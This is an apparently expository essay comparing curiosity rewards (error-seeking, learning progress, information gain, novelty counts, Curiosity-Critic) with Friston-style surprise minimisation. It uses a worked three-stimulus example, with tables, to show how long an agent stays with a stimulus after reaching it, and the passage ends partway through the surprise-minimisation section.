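# Curiosity and surprise minimisation: whether an agent stays with a stimulus once it has reached it

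## The question and the terms it needs

Curiosity is a drive to explore for its own sake, rather than for food or another external reward. Surprise minimisation is a drive to keep what one observes predictable. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed each to explain the behaviour of infants, adults and other animals, and engineers have built both into robots and programs. The formal versions of both drives depend on how badly an agent predicts what it is about to observe, so they are easy to confuse, and over some stretches of behaviour they are impossible to tell apart.

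Suppose two robots share a room with a flashing toy. Both go over and touch it, but one keeps handling it for half an hour while the other leaves after a minute. Someone who watched only the approach would see no difference between them. A drive towards things that are hard to predict will bring a robot to a toy it has never seen, and so will a drive towards things it can learn to predict. A drive to keep surprise low can also do this, if going to look makes the flashing predictable.

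Even what the robots do after reaching the toy has more than one possible explanation. The robot that left may have learned everything about the toy, or it may have found the flashing unpredictable and left to avoid it. The robot that stayed may still be learning, but it may also be stuck watching a random pattern, or have settled beside something it now predicts perfectly.

Here, an *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts in ways that change what it observes next, such as an infant, a rat, or a program moving through a simulated maze. A *stimulus* is anything the agent can observe or act on, like the toy. The agent's *world model* is the part of it that predicts the next observation, given what the agent does. For instance, after the agent has pressed the toy's button a few times, its world model might predict that the next press will produce a red flash. Jürgen Schmidhuber's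 *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) used the term for a module that learns such predictions from past inputs and actions.

*Prediction error* is the difference between what the world model predicted and what the agent observed, such as when the model predicted a red light and the light was blue. This difference can be measured in several ways. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, allow for the distance between the predicted and actual pictures, the distance between learned summaries of those pictures, or a measure based on probabilities. One such probabilistic measure is *surprise* in the technical sense, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the agent observed. Seeing the blue light carries one bit of surprise if the model gave it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the model gave it a probability of one in 1,024.

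A percept can minimise technical surprise and still astonish the person who has it. In a dialogue on surprise minimisation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, Thornton, Friston and Clark describe someone who sees a pink elephant in the middle of the room. That percept may be the interpretation of the scene that leaves the least technical surprise, but the person is still astonished.

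An *intrinsic reward* is a reward that the agent computes from its own predictions or experience and not from an outside task. A robot that scores a point for every flash it failed to predict has an intrinsic reward, whereas a point for carrying the toy to its owner is extrinsic. Designers often add the two rewards together with a weight on the intrinsic one, as Hou, An and Du (2025) do in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguish "intrinsic" from "inside the body". In their sense, a search for surprising situations of any kind is intrinsically motivated. A search for food is not, even though hunger arises inside the animal, because it depends on what the stimulus is.

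*Contact* is the moment at which the agent has reached a stimulus and can observe or act on it directly, as when the robot's gripper closes on the toy. *Engagement after contact* is how long or how often the agent then continues to observe or act on it, such as half an hour for one robot and a minute for the other. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne made a similar distinction in animal behaviour. According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), he distinguished orienting responses, which adjust posture and sense organs, from locomotion towards or away from a stimulus, and both from investigatory responses, which change the object itself. Orienting and locomotion can happen before contact, but investigatory responses generally require it.

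### Low error and falling error

People often describe a curious agent as one that "reduces its prediction error". This can mean that the agent earns reward when its error *falls*, or that it earns reward when its error *is low*, and the two meanings lead to opposite behaviour.

Suppose the robot's error on the toy falls from 8 to 6 over a minute, while its error on a blank wall stays at 0. A robot rewarded for reducing its error gets 2 from the toy and nothing from the wall, so it attends to the toy. A robot rewarded for low error prefers the wall. An hour later, the error on the toy has also fallen to 0. The robot rewarded for reducing its error now gets nothing from the toy and will turn to anything else in the room that it can learn, while the robot rewarded for low error has no reason to leave.

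The usual wording obscures the difference between rewarding low prediction error and rewarding a decrease in it. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, credit Schmidhuber with the idea that a machine should try to reduce prediction error "instead of maximizing or minimizing it". They mean that the machine is rewarded for the decrease itself, and this kind of reward is usually called *learning progress*. In their other paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan set out separate rewards for high error, for improving predictions and for low error, and they remark that a reward for low error will typically not push an organism to explore. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of compression, which means finding a shorter description of what one has observed. On this account, a curious agent is rewarded for shortening its description rather than for having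 a short one, so it has a reason to look for data that it can compress further.

Rewarding a fall in prediction error can also go wrong if the agent subtracts this minute's error from last minute's, whatever it was looking at. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that first tries to predict a leaf moving in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall. Its error drops steeply, although it has learned nothing. The agent has to compare its error on one kind of situation with its earlier error on the same kind. Otherwise, Kaplan and Oudeyer warn, a robot may alternate between hard and easy situations and count each switch as progress.

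The leaf and the wall also show that learning is only one way to reduce error. A robot faced with an unpredictable flashing toy can learn the pattern, change the world by switching the toy off or holding the button so that the light stays on, or avoid the toy by spending its time where nothing flashes. Error falls in every case, but only learning makes the world model better at predicting the toy. An agent therefore earns a properly computed learning-progress reward only by learning, but it can earn a reward for low error in any of these ways. Which one it adopts will depend on which are possible and how much effort they take. This matters for engagement after contact because the robot has to stay by the toy to learn its pattern or hold its button down, whereas avoiding the toy means leaving.

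### What an agent can learn and what it cannot

Someone hearing an unfamiliar melody predicts the next note poorly at first, but nearly perfectly by the tenth hearing. The same person also predicts radio static poorly, and ten hearings don't help, because each crackle is independent of the ones before it. The two prediction errors may start out the same size, but they differ in whether experience reduces them.

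Learning can remove the error on the melody, but the error on the static is *irreducible noise*, the part of prediction error that no amount of learning removes. The corresponding terms in the technical literature are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as ignorance that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the environment or the sensors that would remain even with infinite data. Most stimuli contain some of each, like a melody on a badly tuned radio. Another example is a toy that flashes red or blue at random, half the time each. A beginner's world model may give red too high a probability and so predict worse than it could. Even after the model has learned the true odds, every flash will still produce one bit of surprise.

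In practice, the line between learnable structure and noise also depends on the learner. Bhaskara and Wang treat irreducible noise as a floor under the error and subtract it, so that what is left is learnable. But they point out that a model of limited size and training has a higher floor than an ideal one, since it also fails at some things that a better model could learn. A fugue may be no more learnable than static to a listener who cannot follow four voices. An experimenter therefore needs to know both that a stimulus has a pattern and that the agent can find it.

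*Novelty* is how rarely the agent has met a stimulus before, whether or not the agent can predict it. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, compare three things an infant might watch. Walls do not move, and an infant soon has nothing to learn from watching them. The colour of the next car to pass the window is new each time and cannot be learned. The infant's own hand is hard to predict at first but becomes predictable with practice, and Oudeyer and colleagues expect an infant that seeks learning progress to prefer it.

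### Where the ideas came from

Psychologists in the mid-twentieth century explained motivation by drives such as hunger, which an animal acts to relieve, and they had trouble explaining exploration this way. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that the literature had mostly ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of its strength in higher animals challenged the theories of the time. Berlyne's account began with properties such as novelty, surprisingness, incongruity and complexity, which he called "collative" variables because an organism has to collate, or compare, pieces of information to detect them. These properties raise arousal. According to Wu's summary, Berlyne held that too little stimulation leads to boredom, too much leads to withdrawal, and levels in between lead to exploration.

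That middle level fits a lot of everyday behaviour, but it is hard to define. Oudeyer and colleagues object that "intermediate" needs a frame of reference, and that a moderately complex stimulus may have nothing in it to learn. They prefer learning progress, which produces a preference for the middle as a by-product because an agent can't improve at things that are already very easy or hopelessly hard.

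The earlier version of Schmidhuber's curiosity algorithm, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, gave the controller, the module that chooses actions, an *error-seeking reward*, one proportional to the world model's errors. As the model learned a situation, its errors and the reward shrank, and the controller got "bored" and moved on. Schmidhuber saw that this works only where the errors shrink, and that in an environment with random parts the controller would concentrate on those parts. The 1991 system therefore based its reward on changes in how reliable the predictions were. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

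The failure Schmidhuber identified later became known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent with an error-seeking reward will stay in front of a television showing random static because its prediction error never falls, so it keeps receiving reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even with a perfect world model, such an agent will seek out whatever is most random.

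The idea of surprise minimisation comes from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston put forward in the 2000s. The principle starts from the fact that an organism survives only within a narrow range of conditions. A fish on dry land, for example, is in a state that is improbable, and therefore surprising, for a fish, and it will soon die there. Organisms must therefore keep their surprise low over the long run. They cannot calculate surprise directly, so on Friston's account they minimise free energy, which they can calculate and which is never smaller than surprise. They do this by revising their predictions and by acting to make their predictions come true.

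The obvious objection to surprise minimisation is the dark-room problem. An agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, but most animals do not. Thornton and colleagues reply that a dark room is itself surprising to an agent whose model predicts a richer world.

An agent that keeps watching static and an agent that stays in the dark would look alike if we measured only how long they stay, since neither leaves. They differ in prediction error, which is very high for the static and very low in the dark.

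### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorist can start from an exactly defined reward and an assumption about how an agent's error changes with exposure, then work out what the agent should do once it reaches a stimulus. Comparing the results for two drives shows when behaviour can distinguish them, but not which drive any real animal has.

In a simulation or a robot, the experimenter knows what the drive is, having written it, and also knows which parts of the world are noise. In Schmidhuber's 1991 test, the agent moved through a world of 100 states that responded partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and he could score the world model on the rule-governed responses alone. The experimenter can also change one component and keep the rest. Kaplan and Oudeyer stress that the same learning system can be put into a different body or environment, which no psychologist can do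 with a child. Such work shows that a drive is sufficient to produce a pattern of behaviour, but an infant may show the same pattern through a different mechanism.

Behavioural experiments test infants directly, and what they can show depends on the choice of stimuli. *Habituation*, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus, fits more than one explanation. If interest in a melody fades as the melody becomes familiar, the listener might be seeking error, which has run low, or learning progress, which has stopped. Static separates the two explanations, because the listener's error stays high while learning progress stays at zero. But the experimenter has to infer the subject's predictions, and subjects also stop for other reasons, such as tiredness or fear. Oudeyer and colleagues note that rats, monkeys, infants and adults have all avoided novel things in some experiments.

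Brain recordings can detect a response before there is any behaviour to time. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys chose between two cues before receiving a large or a small reward. One cue indicated which reward was coming, the other was uninformative, and the choice had no effect on the reward. The monkeys came to prefer the informative cue, and dopamine neurons, which also respond to rewards, fired slightly more when the animals expected to see it. This is good evidence that monkeys value information for its own sake. It doesn't show why they value it, because a monkey that seeks *information gain* (a change in its beliefs about how the world works) would choose the same cue as a monkey that dislikes uncertainty.

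## What curiosity rewards predict once the stimulus is reached

A curious agent has a reason to stay with a stimulus as long as looking at it again gives the agent more intrinsic reward than it could get elsewhere. How long this lasts depends on how the reward changes as the agent gets to know the stimulus. Researchers call several rewards "curiosity", and these rewards change in very different ways.

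Suppose a room contains three stimuli. A is a lamp with a steady light, B is a display that repeats a learnable pattern, and C is a display that shows a new flip of a fair coin each time the agent looks. Each look counts as one visit, even if the agent stays at the same stimulus. Each visit halves the agent's prediction error on A and reduces it by a tenth on B, so after n visits the error is 0.5ⁿ on A and 0.9ⁿ on B. On C the squared error is always 0.25, because the agent's model predicts 0.5 from the start and each result is either 0 or 1.

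Moving between the stimuli carries no penalty, learning about one does not change the errors on the others, and the agent always picks the stimulus that offers the most reward on the next visit. The table gives the error on each stimulus after various numbers of visits, and how much the next visit would reduce it. Visiting C never reduces its error.

| Visits so far | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Next fall on A | Next fall on B |
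|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.059 |
| 13 | below 0.001 | 0.254 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 14 | below 0.001 | 0.229 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 15 | below 0.001 | 0.206 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.021 |
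| 16 | below 0.001 | 0.185 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.019 |

### Rewarding the error

An error-seeking agent earns the current prediction error itself. If e(n) is the error after n visits, the reward for the next visit is

r = e(n).

With enough visits, learning reduces e(n) to the irreducible noise, so the reward tends to 0 on A and B and stays at 0.25 on C.

At the start, A and B each offer a reward of 1, so the agent ignores C. After two visits, the error on A is 0.25, level with C. The agent may visit A a third time if it breaks the tie in favour of A, but the error then falls to 0.125 and the agent has no reason to return. The error on B falls more slowly. It is 0.254 after 13 visits, still slightly above C, and 0.229 after the fourteenth. From then on C offers the highest reward, and the agent stays there for ever, as in the noisy-TV problem.

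The agent also stops learning about B while nearly a quarter of the original error is left. If C were noisier, with an error of 0.5, the agent would drop B sooner, after 7 visits. The noisiest stimulus within reach therefore determines how well the agent learns about everything else. A time penalty of 0.02 per visit barely helps, because C still yields a net reward of 0.23 each time.

Planning ahead helps an agent in the three-stimulus room only for a while. Nagel (2023) argues in *Knowledge and surprise* that if surprise works as a reward, an agent that learns from its rewards will give up the small surprise of a coin flip for actions that may bring larger surprises in the long run. But even with perfect foresight, the agent can collect no more than 2 in total from A (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and no more than 10 from B, whereas it can keep collecting 0.25 from C indefinitely.

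Nagel's argument is stronger in a world where there are always new things to learn. A new lamp yields a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the second, so looking for one is better than staying with C if the search takes fewer than four unrewarded steps. An error-seeker gets stuck when noise is nearby and anything new is far away.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Learning progress is the error before the agent learns from a visit, minus the error afterwards:

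r = e(n) − e(n + 1).

Irreducible noise appears in both terms, so it cancels. The reward is 0.5ⁿ⁺¹ for A, 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ for B and 0 for C. It tends to 0 on every stimulus because the error eventually stops falling, whatever level it settles at.

The rewards from successive visits add up in a simple way. Over N visits to one stimulus the agent collects

[e(0) − e(1)] + [e(1) − e(2)] + … + [e(N − 1) − e(N)] = e(0) − e(N),

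because every error in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. However long the agent stays, it can never collect more than 1 from A, 1 from B and nothing from C.

Even as its rewards shrink, the agent leaves only if its time has some other use. With nothing else to do, it would go back and forth between A and B forever for less and less reward, making six or seven visits to B for every visit to A. Suppose the time each visit takes would be worth 0.02 elsewhere. The agent starts with three visits to A, worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. It then turns to B, where the first visit is worth 0.1, and returns to A twice, each time because the next visit there is worth more than the next visit to B. It leaves when no visit is worth 0.02 any more, after 5 visits to A, 16 to B and none to C.

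Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, describe the same ordering with four imaginary activities. Their agent takes up the activity with the steepest learning curve, switches to the next steepest when that curve flattens, and leaves the other two alone. They call a situation of maximal progress a "progress niche". It depends on the learner's body and existing knowledge as well as on the environment, and it disappears as the learner exploits it.

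*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) concludes that, under this reward, an agent sitting in the dark and one watching white noise on a screen should both be bored, since neither can make further progress.

### Information gain and novelty

Information gain measures learning by the change in the agent's beliefs, where learning progress uses the change in its errors. The agent considers several hypotheses about a stimulus and gives each a probability. An observation shifts these probabilities from p_old to p_new, and the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

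r = Σ p_new(h) × log [p_new(h) / p_old(h)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h. The reward is zero if the observation leaves the beliefs as they were. Schmidhuber dates his own use of this measure as a curiosity reward to 1995.

If the agent starts with 16 equally likely hypotheses about the pattern on B, it gains 4 bits by finding the right one, and on average it cannot gain more however long it watches. On C, an agent that already knows the coin is fair gains nothing. If it starts out considering every possible bias equally likely, it gains about 0.28 bits from the first flip. After n flips, it gains roughly 0.7/n bits from the next one, which is less than 0.01 after a hundred flips. Such an agent will watch an unfamiliar coin for a time and then lose interest, even though it predicts each flip no better than it did at the start.

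What counts as information depends on which hypotheses the agent can consider. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a learner that only tracks how often each digit occurs. That learner would leave a display of the digits, just as it leaves C.

Count-based novelty ignores prediction altogether. In the usual version, which Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, take as their starting point, the reward shrinks with the square root of the number of visits N:

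r = 1/√N.

The reward tends to 0 at the same rate on every stimulus. The agent always goes to the stimulus it has visited least, so it rotates through A, B and C. After 300 visits, it has visited each one 100 times and the reward is down to 0.1 everywhere. It spends as much time on the coin as on the pattern or the lamp, because the formula doesn't take into account whether a stimulus can be learned. The agent never gets stuck on one stimulus, but it keeps returning to all of them. With a penalty of 0.02 per visit, it would stop only after visiting each stimulus about 2,500 times.

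The even rotation does not depend on the square root. In *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026) prove that an intrinsic reward must have the form f(1/p) if it depends only on the agent's information and not on how the agent represents it. Here p is the share of time the agent spends in a state, and f is a strictly concave function (its graph curves downwards).

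For the three stimuli, the average reward is then

p_A f(1/p_A) + p_B f(1/p_B) + p_C f(1/p_C).

For a concave function, the average of the function's values is never more than its value at the average. Each of the three stimuli contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average of 1/p, so that average is 3 and the agent can earn at most f(3). It earns that much only if it divides its time equally among the stimuli.

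Information gain and novelty both fade with familiarity, but information gain fades faster. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a model that learns how often each state occurs, the information gain from one more visit is at most 1/N after N visits. After 100 visits it is no more than 0.01, while the novelty reward is still 0.1. They regard the novelty reward's slower decline as an advantage. Kolter and Ng had already shown that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. An agent with such a bonus saves time by losing interest quickly, but it may therefore stop exploring before it has found where the external rewards are.

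Counting visits also requires deciding what counts as the same stimulus. If the agent counts individual pictures and each picture at C consists of 200 random black or white dots, it will almost never see the same picture twice. The novelty-seeker then gets stuck at C, just as the error-seeker does.

An agent in a large world rarely meets exactly the same state again, so Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a *pseudo-count*. They calculate it from how much the model's probability for a picture rises after the picture appears once more. For a picture that appeared in 4 of 100 observations, another appearance raises the probability from 4/100 to 5/101, and their formula recovers the count of 4 from that rise. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the rise, on a logarithmic scale, is close to a measure of learning progress. In practice, then, rewards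 based on counts and rewards based on learning progress are more similar than their definitions suggest.

### Why progress is hard to measure

In the example, the agent simply knows how much the next visit will reduce its error. A real agent has to estimate this from its past errors. Kaplan and Oudeyer use

progress = (mean error some time ago) − (mean error now),

where each mean covers a window of recent predictions. The designer has to choose how long the window is and how far back to look. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, set both to 150 predictions.

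A long window makes the agent slow to detect that its progress has slowed. Suppose the agent at B compares the mean of its last ten errors with the mean of the ten before. After 20 visits, the means are 0.227 and 0.651, an average fall of 0.042 per visit, but the next visit will reduce the error by only 0.012. With the staying cost of 0.02, this agent makes 28 visits to B instead of 16.

A short window has the opposite fault, because it counts chance drops in error as learning. If the agent's model wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.6, its squared error at C is 0.16 on heads and 0.36 on tails. When heads follows tails, the error falls by 0.2, ten times the staying cost, even though the agent has learned nothing. Comparing two windows of ten flips reduces the typical false progress to about 0.005 per visit, well below the staying cost.

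The same fluctuations can hide slow learning. Suppose the error on a fourth stimulus falls as 0.999ⁿ. A thousand visits would remove almost two thirds of the error, but each visit removes at most 0.001. If the readings fluctuate as much as those at C, an agent with ten-visit windows cannot tell this stimulus from noise. Windows of 150 visits would let it do so, but would be far too long for A and B, so no single window suits every stimulus in the room. Schmidhuber's account allows for such mistakes because his agent gets bored with anything that seems likely, from its experience so far, to stay unpredictable, and with anything that takes too much effort to learn.

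The agent must also measure progress by comparing similar situations, or it will count a turn from the leaf to the wall as progress. But Kaplan and Oudeyer found that comparing only nearly identical situations fails too. A robot that squashes a plastic toy on the ground to hear the noise may learn the effect in a few tries, after which its measured progress is zero. It would never try squashing the toy on a sofa. Their solution is to let the agent form categories, starting with one for everything. In the version they tested, the agent splits a category once it holds 250 examples, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each new category as similar as possible.

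Forgetting causes a different problem. Suppose that while the agent studies B, its error on A rises from 0.031 back to 0.25. The next visit to A then brings progress of 0.125, and the agent returns for three visits. These visits may be just what a forgetful learner needs. But if the agent is rewarded for relearning and isn't penalised for forgetting, it can forget and relearn A forever, gaining a reward of about 0.22 each time.

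Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out how to prevent an agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises it.) They measure the agent's error on a fixed set of test cases that the agent can neither choose nor alter, and they count every rise in error as a negative reward. The rewards then add up to the starting error minus the final error, so a round of forgetting and relearning adds nothing. Pure noise can yield only a limited total, because the error on it cannot fall below a floor. If the designer ignores the negative rewards, the agent can again accumulate reward by forgetting and relearning.

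The bound also fails if the agent measures progress on whatever it is looking at. In one test, this overstated the real improvement about fortyfold. Even with a fixed, finite set of test cases, the agent's total reward can exceed its true improvement by up to twice the largest gap between its score on the set and its true error. That gap can be large if the model can memorise the cases.

This gives engineers a clear rule, but someone has to choose the test cases beforehand. An infant, or a robot in an unfamiliar house, has no such test cases and must judge its progress on what it encounters.

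### Curiosity-Critic

In April 2026 Bhaskara and Wang proposed a reward, Curiosity-Critic, that takes the agent's whole history into account. They object that one-step progress looks only at the current observation and ignores what the same learning step does to the agent's other predictions. Their ideal reward is

r = Σ [error under the old model − error under the updated model],

where the sum runs over everything the agent has observed so far. Learning B would earn more if it also improved predictions about a similar pattern, and less if it made the agent forget A.

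Computing this reward directly would be very slow. After 10,000 steps, the agent would have to retest its model on 10,000 past observations before it could take the next step. But the sum telescopes. If the error on an observation is 0.8 when the agent makes it, and later 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the improvements add up to 0.7, which is the first error minus the last. Over a whole run, each visit therefore contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. (This is exact if the agent gives later rewards the same weight as early ones.)

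The agent does not know in advance what its error will be at the end of training. Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error that a fully trained model would still make on that kind of observation:

r = e(n) − floor.

A second network, the critic, estimates the floor by learning to predict the world model's error on an observation just after the model has learned from it. Bhaskara and Wang argue that this is easier than predicting the observation, because the critic only has to learn how hard the observation is to predict. In their grid-world test, the critic came within 5 percent of the true floor on noisy observations after 400 of 35,000 steps.

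Older rewards are special cases of this formula. Setting the floor to 0 gives the error-seeking reward, and setting it to the error after one learning step gives the one-step progress reward.

If the critic's estimate of the floor were exact, the reward would be 0.5ⁿ on A, 0.9ⁿ on B and 0 on C. With a staying cost of 0.02, the agent would visit A 6 times, B 38 times and C not at all. It would stay with B more than twice as long as the progress-seeker, because its reward measures how much is left to learn rather than how fast the agent is learning. This should help with stimuli that are slow to learn, which a progress-seeker abandons.

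A learned critic may lose some of this advantage. While the model is still learning B, its error just after a learning step is almost as high as it was before the step. A critic that predicted this error perfectly would turn the reward back into one-step progress, and the agent would leave B after 16 visits. Bhaskara and Wang describe the best way to estimate the floor as an open question.

Bhaskara and Wang's plainer account of the method also describes a self-correcting loop. If the critic estimates the floor of C at 0.1, the agent earns 0.15 per visit and keeps coming back. Each visit gives the critic another example, until its estimate rises to 0.25 and the agent leaves. The loop corrects overestimates less reliably. If the critic's estimate for the floor of B is too high, the agent stays away and gathers no examples that would correct it. The mistake then persists unless the agent comes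 back by chance or the critic learns from similar stimuli.

Forgetting also remains a problem. If studying B pushes the error on A back up to 0.25, the agent earns 0.25 again on its next visit to A, and the simplified reward never penalises it for forgetting.

### Seeking rewards that are better than expected

The prediction errors so far concern what the agent observes. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses errors about *reward* instead, to explain how an agent chooses its own goals. The agent picks a goal, such as the end of a maze, and receives a reward R of 1 whenever it is in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The value V of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent does not know V, so it works with an estimate, V̂. At each step it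 can compare the estimate with what happens:

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. This reward prediction error is positive if things turn out better than the agent expected, and negative if they turn out worse.

Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals by their *expected prediction error*, U, which is the average of

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

The first three terms are

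δ₀ = R(s₀) + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γR(s₁) + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²R(s₂) + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂).

The γV̂(s₁) in δ₀ cancels the −γV̂(s₁) in γδ₁, the γ²V̂(s₂) in γδ₁ cancels the −γ²V̂(s₂) in γ²δ₂, and so on. Only the rewards and the initial −V̂(s₀) are left. The average of the discounted rewards is, by definition, the true value V(s₀), so

U = V − V̂.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the game ends at a goal two steps away. The true value of the starting state is 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent's estimates for the three states on the way are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, its errors are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.4. The discounted errors add up to 0.15 + 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.51, which is 0.81 − 0.3.

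The derivation holds only if V̂ stays bounded, so that the term left at the end of the sum goes to zero, and stays fixed or nearly fixed while the errors accumulate. If V̂ changes, the estimate that the agent adds at one step differs from the one it subtracts at the next, and the two don't cancel.

Suppose the game does not end at the goal. An agent that stays there receives 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so an agent that maximises value will stay. If it can also choose its goals, it will keep choosing the nearest one it can reach. For an agent that maximises U, the goal is worth 10 only while its estimate V̂ is still 0. As V̂ rises to 10, U falls to 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to stay or retrace its route. Nor is the agent attracted to a goal it knows it cannot reach, since V and V̂ are then both close to 0.

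At U = 0 everywhere, the agent would be indifferent between a good goal and a bad one, as long as it had judged both correctly. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture,

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂,

where the weight α runs from 0 (only expected prediction error counts) to 1 (only value counts). Say that the agent has fully learned the goal worth 10, and that another goal is worth 4 although the agent's estimate for it is only 1. The old goal scores 10α and the new one 3 + α, so the agent moves on if α is less than one third. Once it has learned the new goal too, the scores are 10α and 4α, and it goes back to the better one. With a small α, then, the agent explores as long as it can still find pleasant surprises, and afterwards settles for the best thing it knows.

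Reward errors have a sign, so errors caused by noise can cancel out on average. Errors about observations have only a size, because seeing blue after predicting red is neither better nor worse than expected. Suppose C gives a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent has learned the odds. Its reward errors are then +0.5 and −0.5, which average 0, so the expected prediction error gives it no reason to stay. If the agent ignored the sign, it would get a curiosity reward of 0.5 on every flip and be stuck again.

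Another of Gershman's reasons for keeping the sign is that an agent that seeks reward errors of either sign may spend a lot of time in places that are worse than it expected. But keeping the sign also means that an agent that overestimates a goal has a negative U and will avoid the goal, along with any information that might correct the estimate.

This account explains engagement with goals better than engagement with displays once the agent has reached them. If B never gives any reward and the agent expects none, there is no reward error, however little the agent knows about B's pattern. The agent would study B only after adopting a goal that required it, such as making the display show a particular picture.

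The agent cannot calculate U directly, because U depends on the true value V, which the agent does not know. If it did know V, it could correct V̂ at once and U would vanish. It therefore has to forecast which goals will turn out better than it expects. Gershman points to an existing algorithm, Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias, that makes a related forecast for single actions. But Gershman describes the framework as "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". It is still unclear which settings would make an agent cover many goals efficiently, and whether the method would work with a very large number of possible goals.

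## What surprise minimisation predicts once the stimulus is reached

On Friston's account, organisms keep surprise low by minimising free energy, both when they revise their beliefs and when they act. A toy with a flashing light can illustrate this.

### Free energy

Suppose an agent watches a toy that has two modes. In red mode, nine flashes out of ten are red, and in blue mode, one in ten is. The agent initially thinks the two modes are equally likely, then sees a red flash. Under its model, the flash had a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it carries one bit of surprise.

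This sum runs over every hidden cause that could have produced the flash. Two causes are easy to add up, but a real scene has far too many. The agent can instead work with a belief q, which gives each hidden state x a probability, and calculate the free energy of that belief after an observation o:

F = Σ q(x) × log [q(x) / p(o, x)].

Here p(o, x) is the model's joint probability of the observation and the state. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) derives the bound on surprise from this formula. Free energy exceeds surprise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the belief it should hold given the observation.

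If the agent still thinks the modes equally likely after the red flash, its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it raises the probability of red mode to 0.9, as the laws of probability require, its free energy falls to 1 bit. In the theory, this revision of beliefs is perception. It cannot lower free energy any further, because the flash has already happened.

To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to act. It now expects the next flash to be red with a probability of 0.82, so its surprise will average 0.68 bits if it only watches. If it knows of a button that keeps the light red, it can press the button and reduce its surprise to zero. Friston, Thornton and Clark add that development or evolution can also reduce surprise, more slowly, by changing the model.

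Free energy is also the sum of two parts, inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy measures how badly the agent's belief explains the observation, and complexity measures how far the agent had to move its belief to explain it. After the red flash, the revised belief has 0.47 bits of inaccuracy and 0.53 bits of complexity. Free energy therefore includes a penalty for changing beliefs, which becomes important when the agent plans ahead.

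### Where a surprise minimiser settles

The simplest reward for low surprise is minus the current prediction error,

r = −e(n).

In the room with three stimuli, the error starts at 1 on both lamp A and patterned display B, and stays at 0.25 on coin display C. An agent that looks one visit ahead goes to C because its error is lowest. Visiting C doesn't change the errors on A and B, so the agent faces the same choice next time and stays at C for ever.

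The error-seeking agent also ends up at C, although its reward is the exact opposite of the short-sighted surprise minimiser's. It first learns A and most of B, whereas the surprise minimiser goes straight to C and learns nothing. An observer who saw only the end would find both agents watching the same random display.

An agent that plans further ahead adds up the errors it will encounter. The table gives the total for N visits to a single stimulus.

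| Visits ahead (N) | Total error on A | Total error on B | Total error on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 5.22 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 5.70 | 2.00 |
| 39 | 2.00 | 9.84 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 9.85 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 25.00 |

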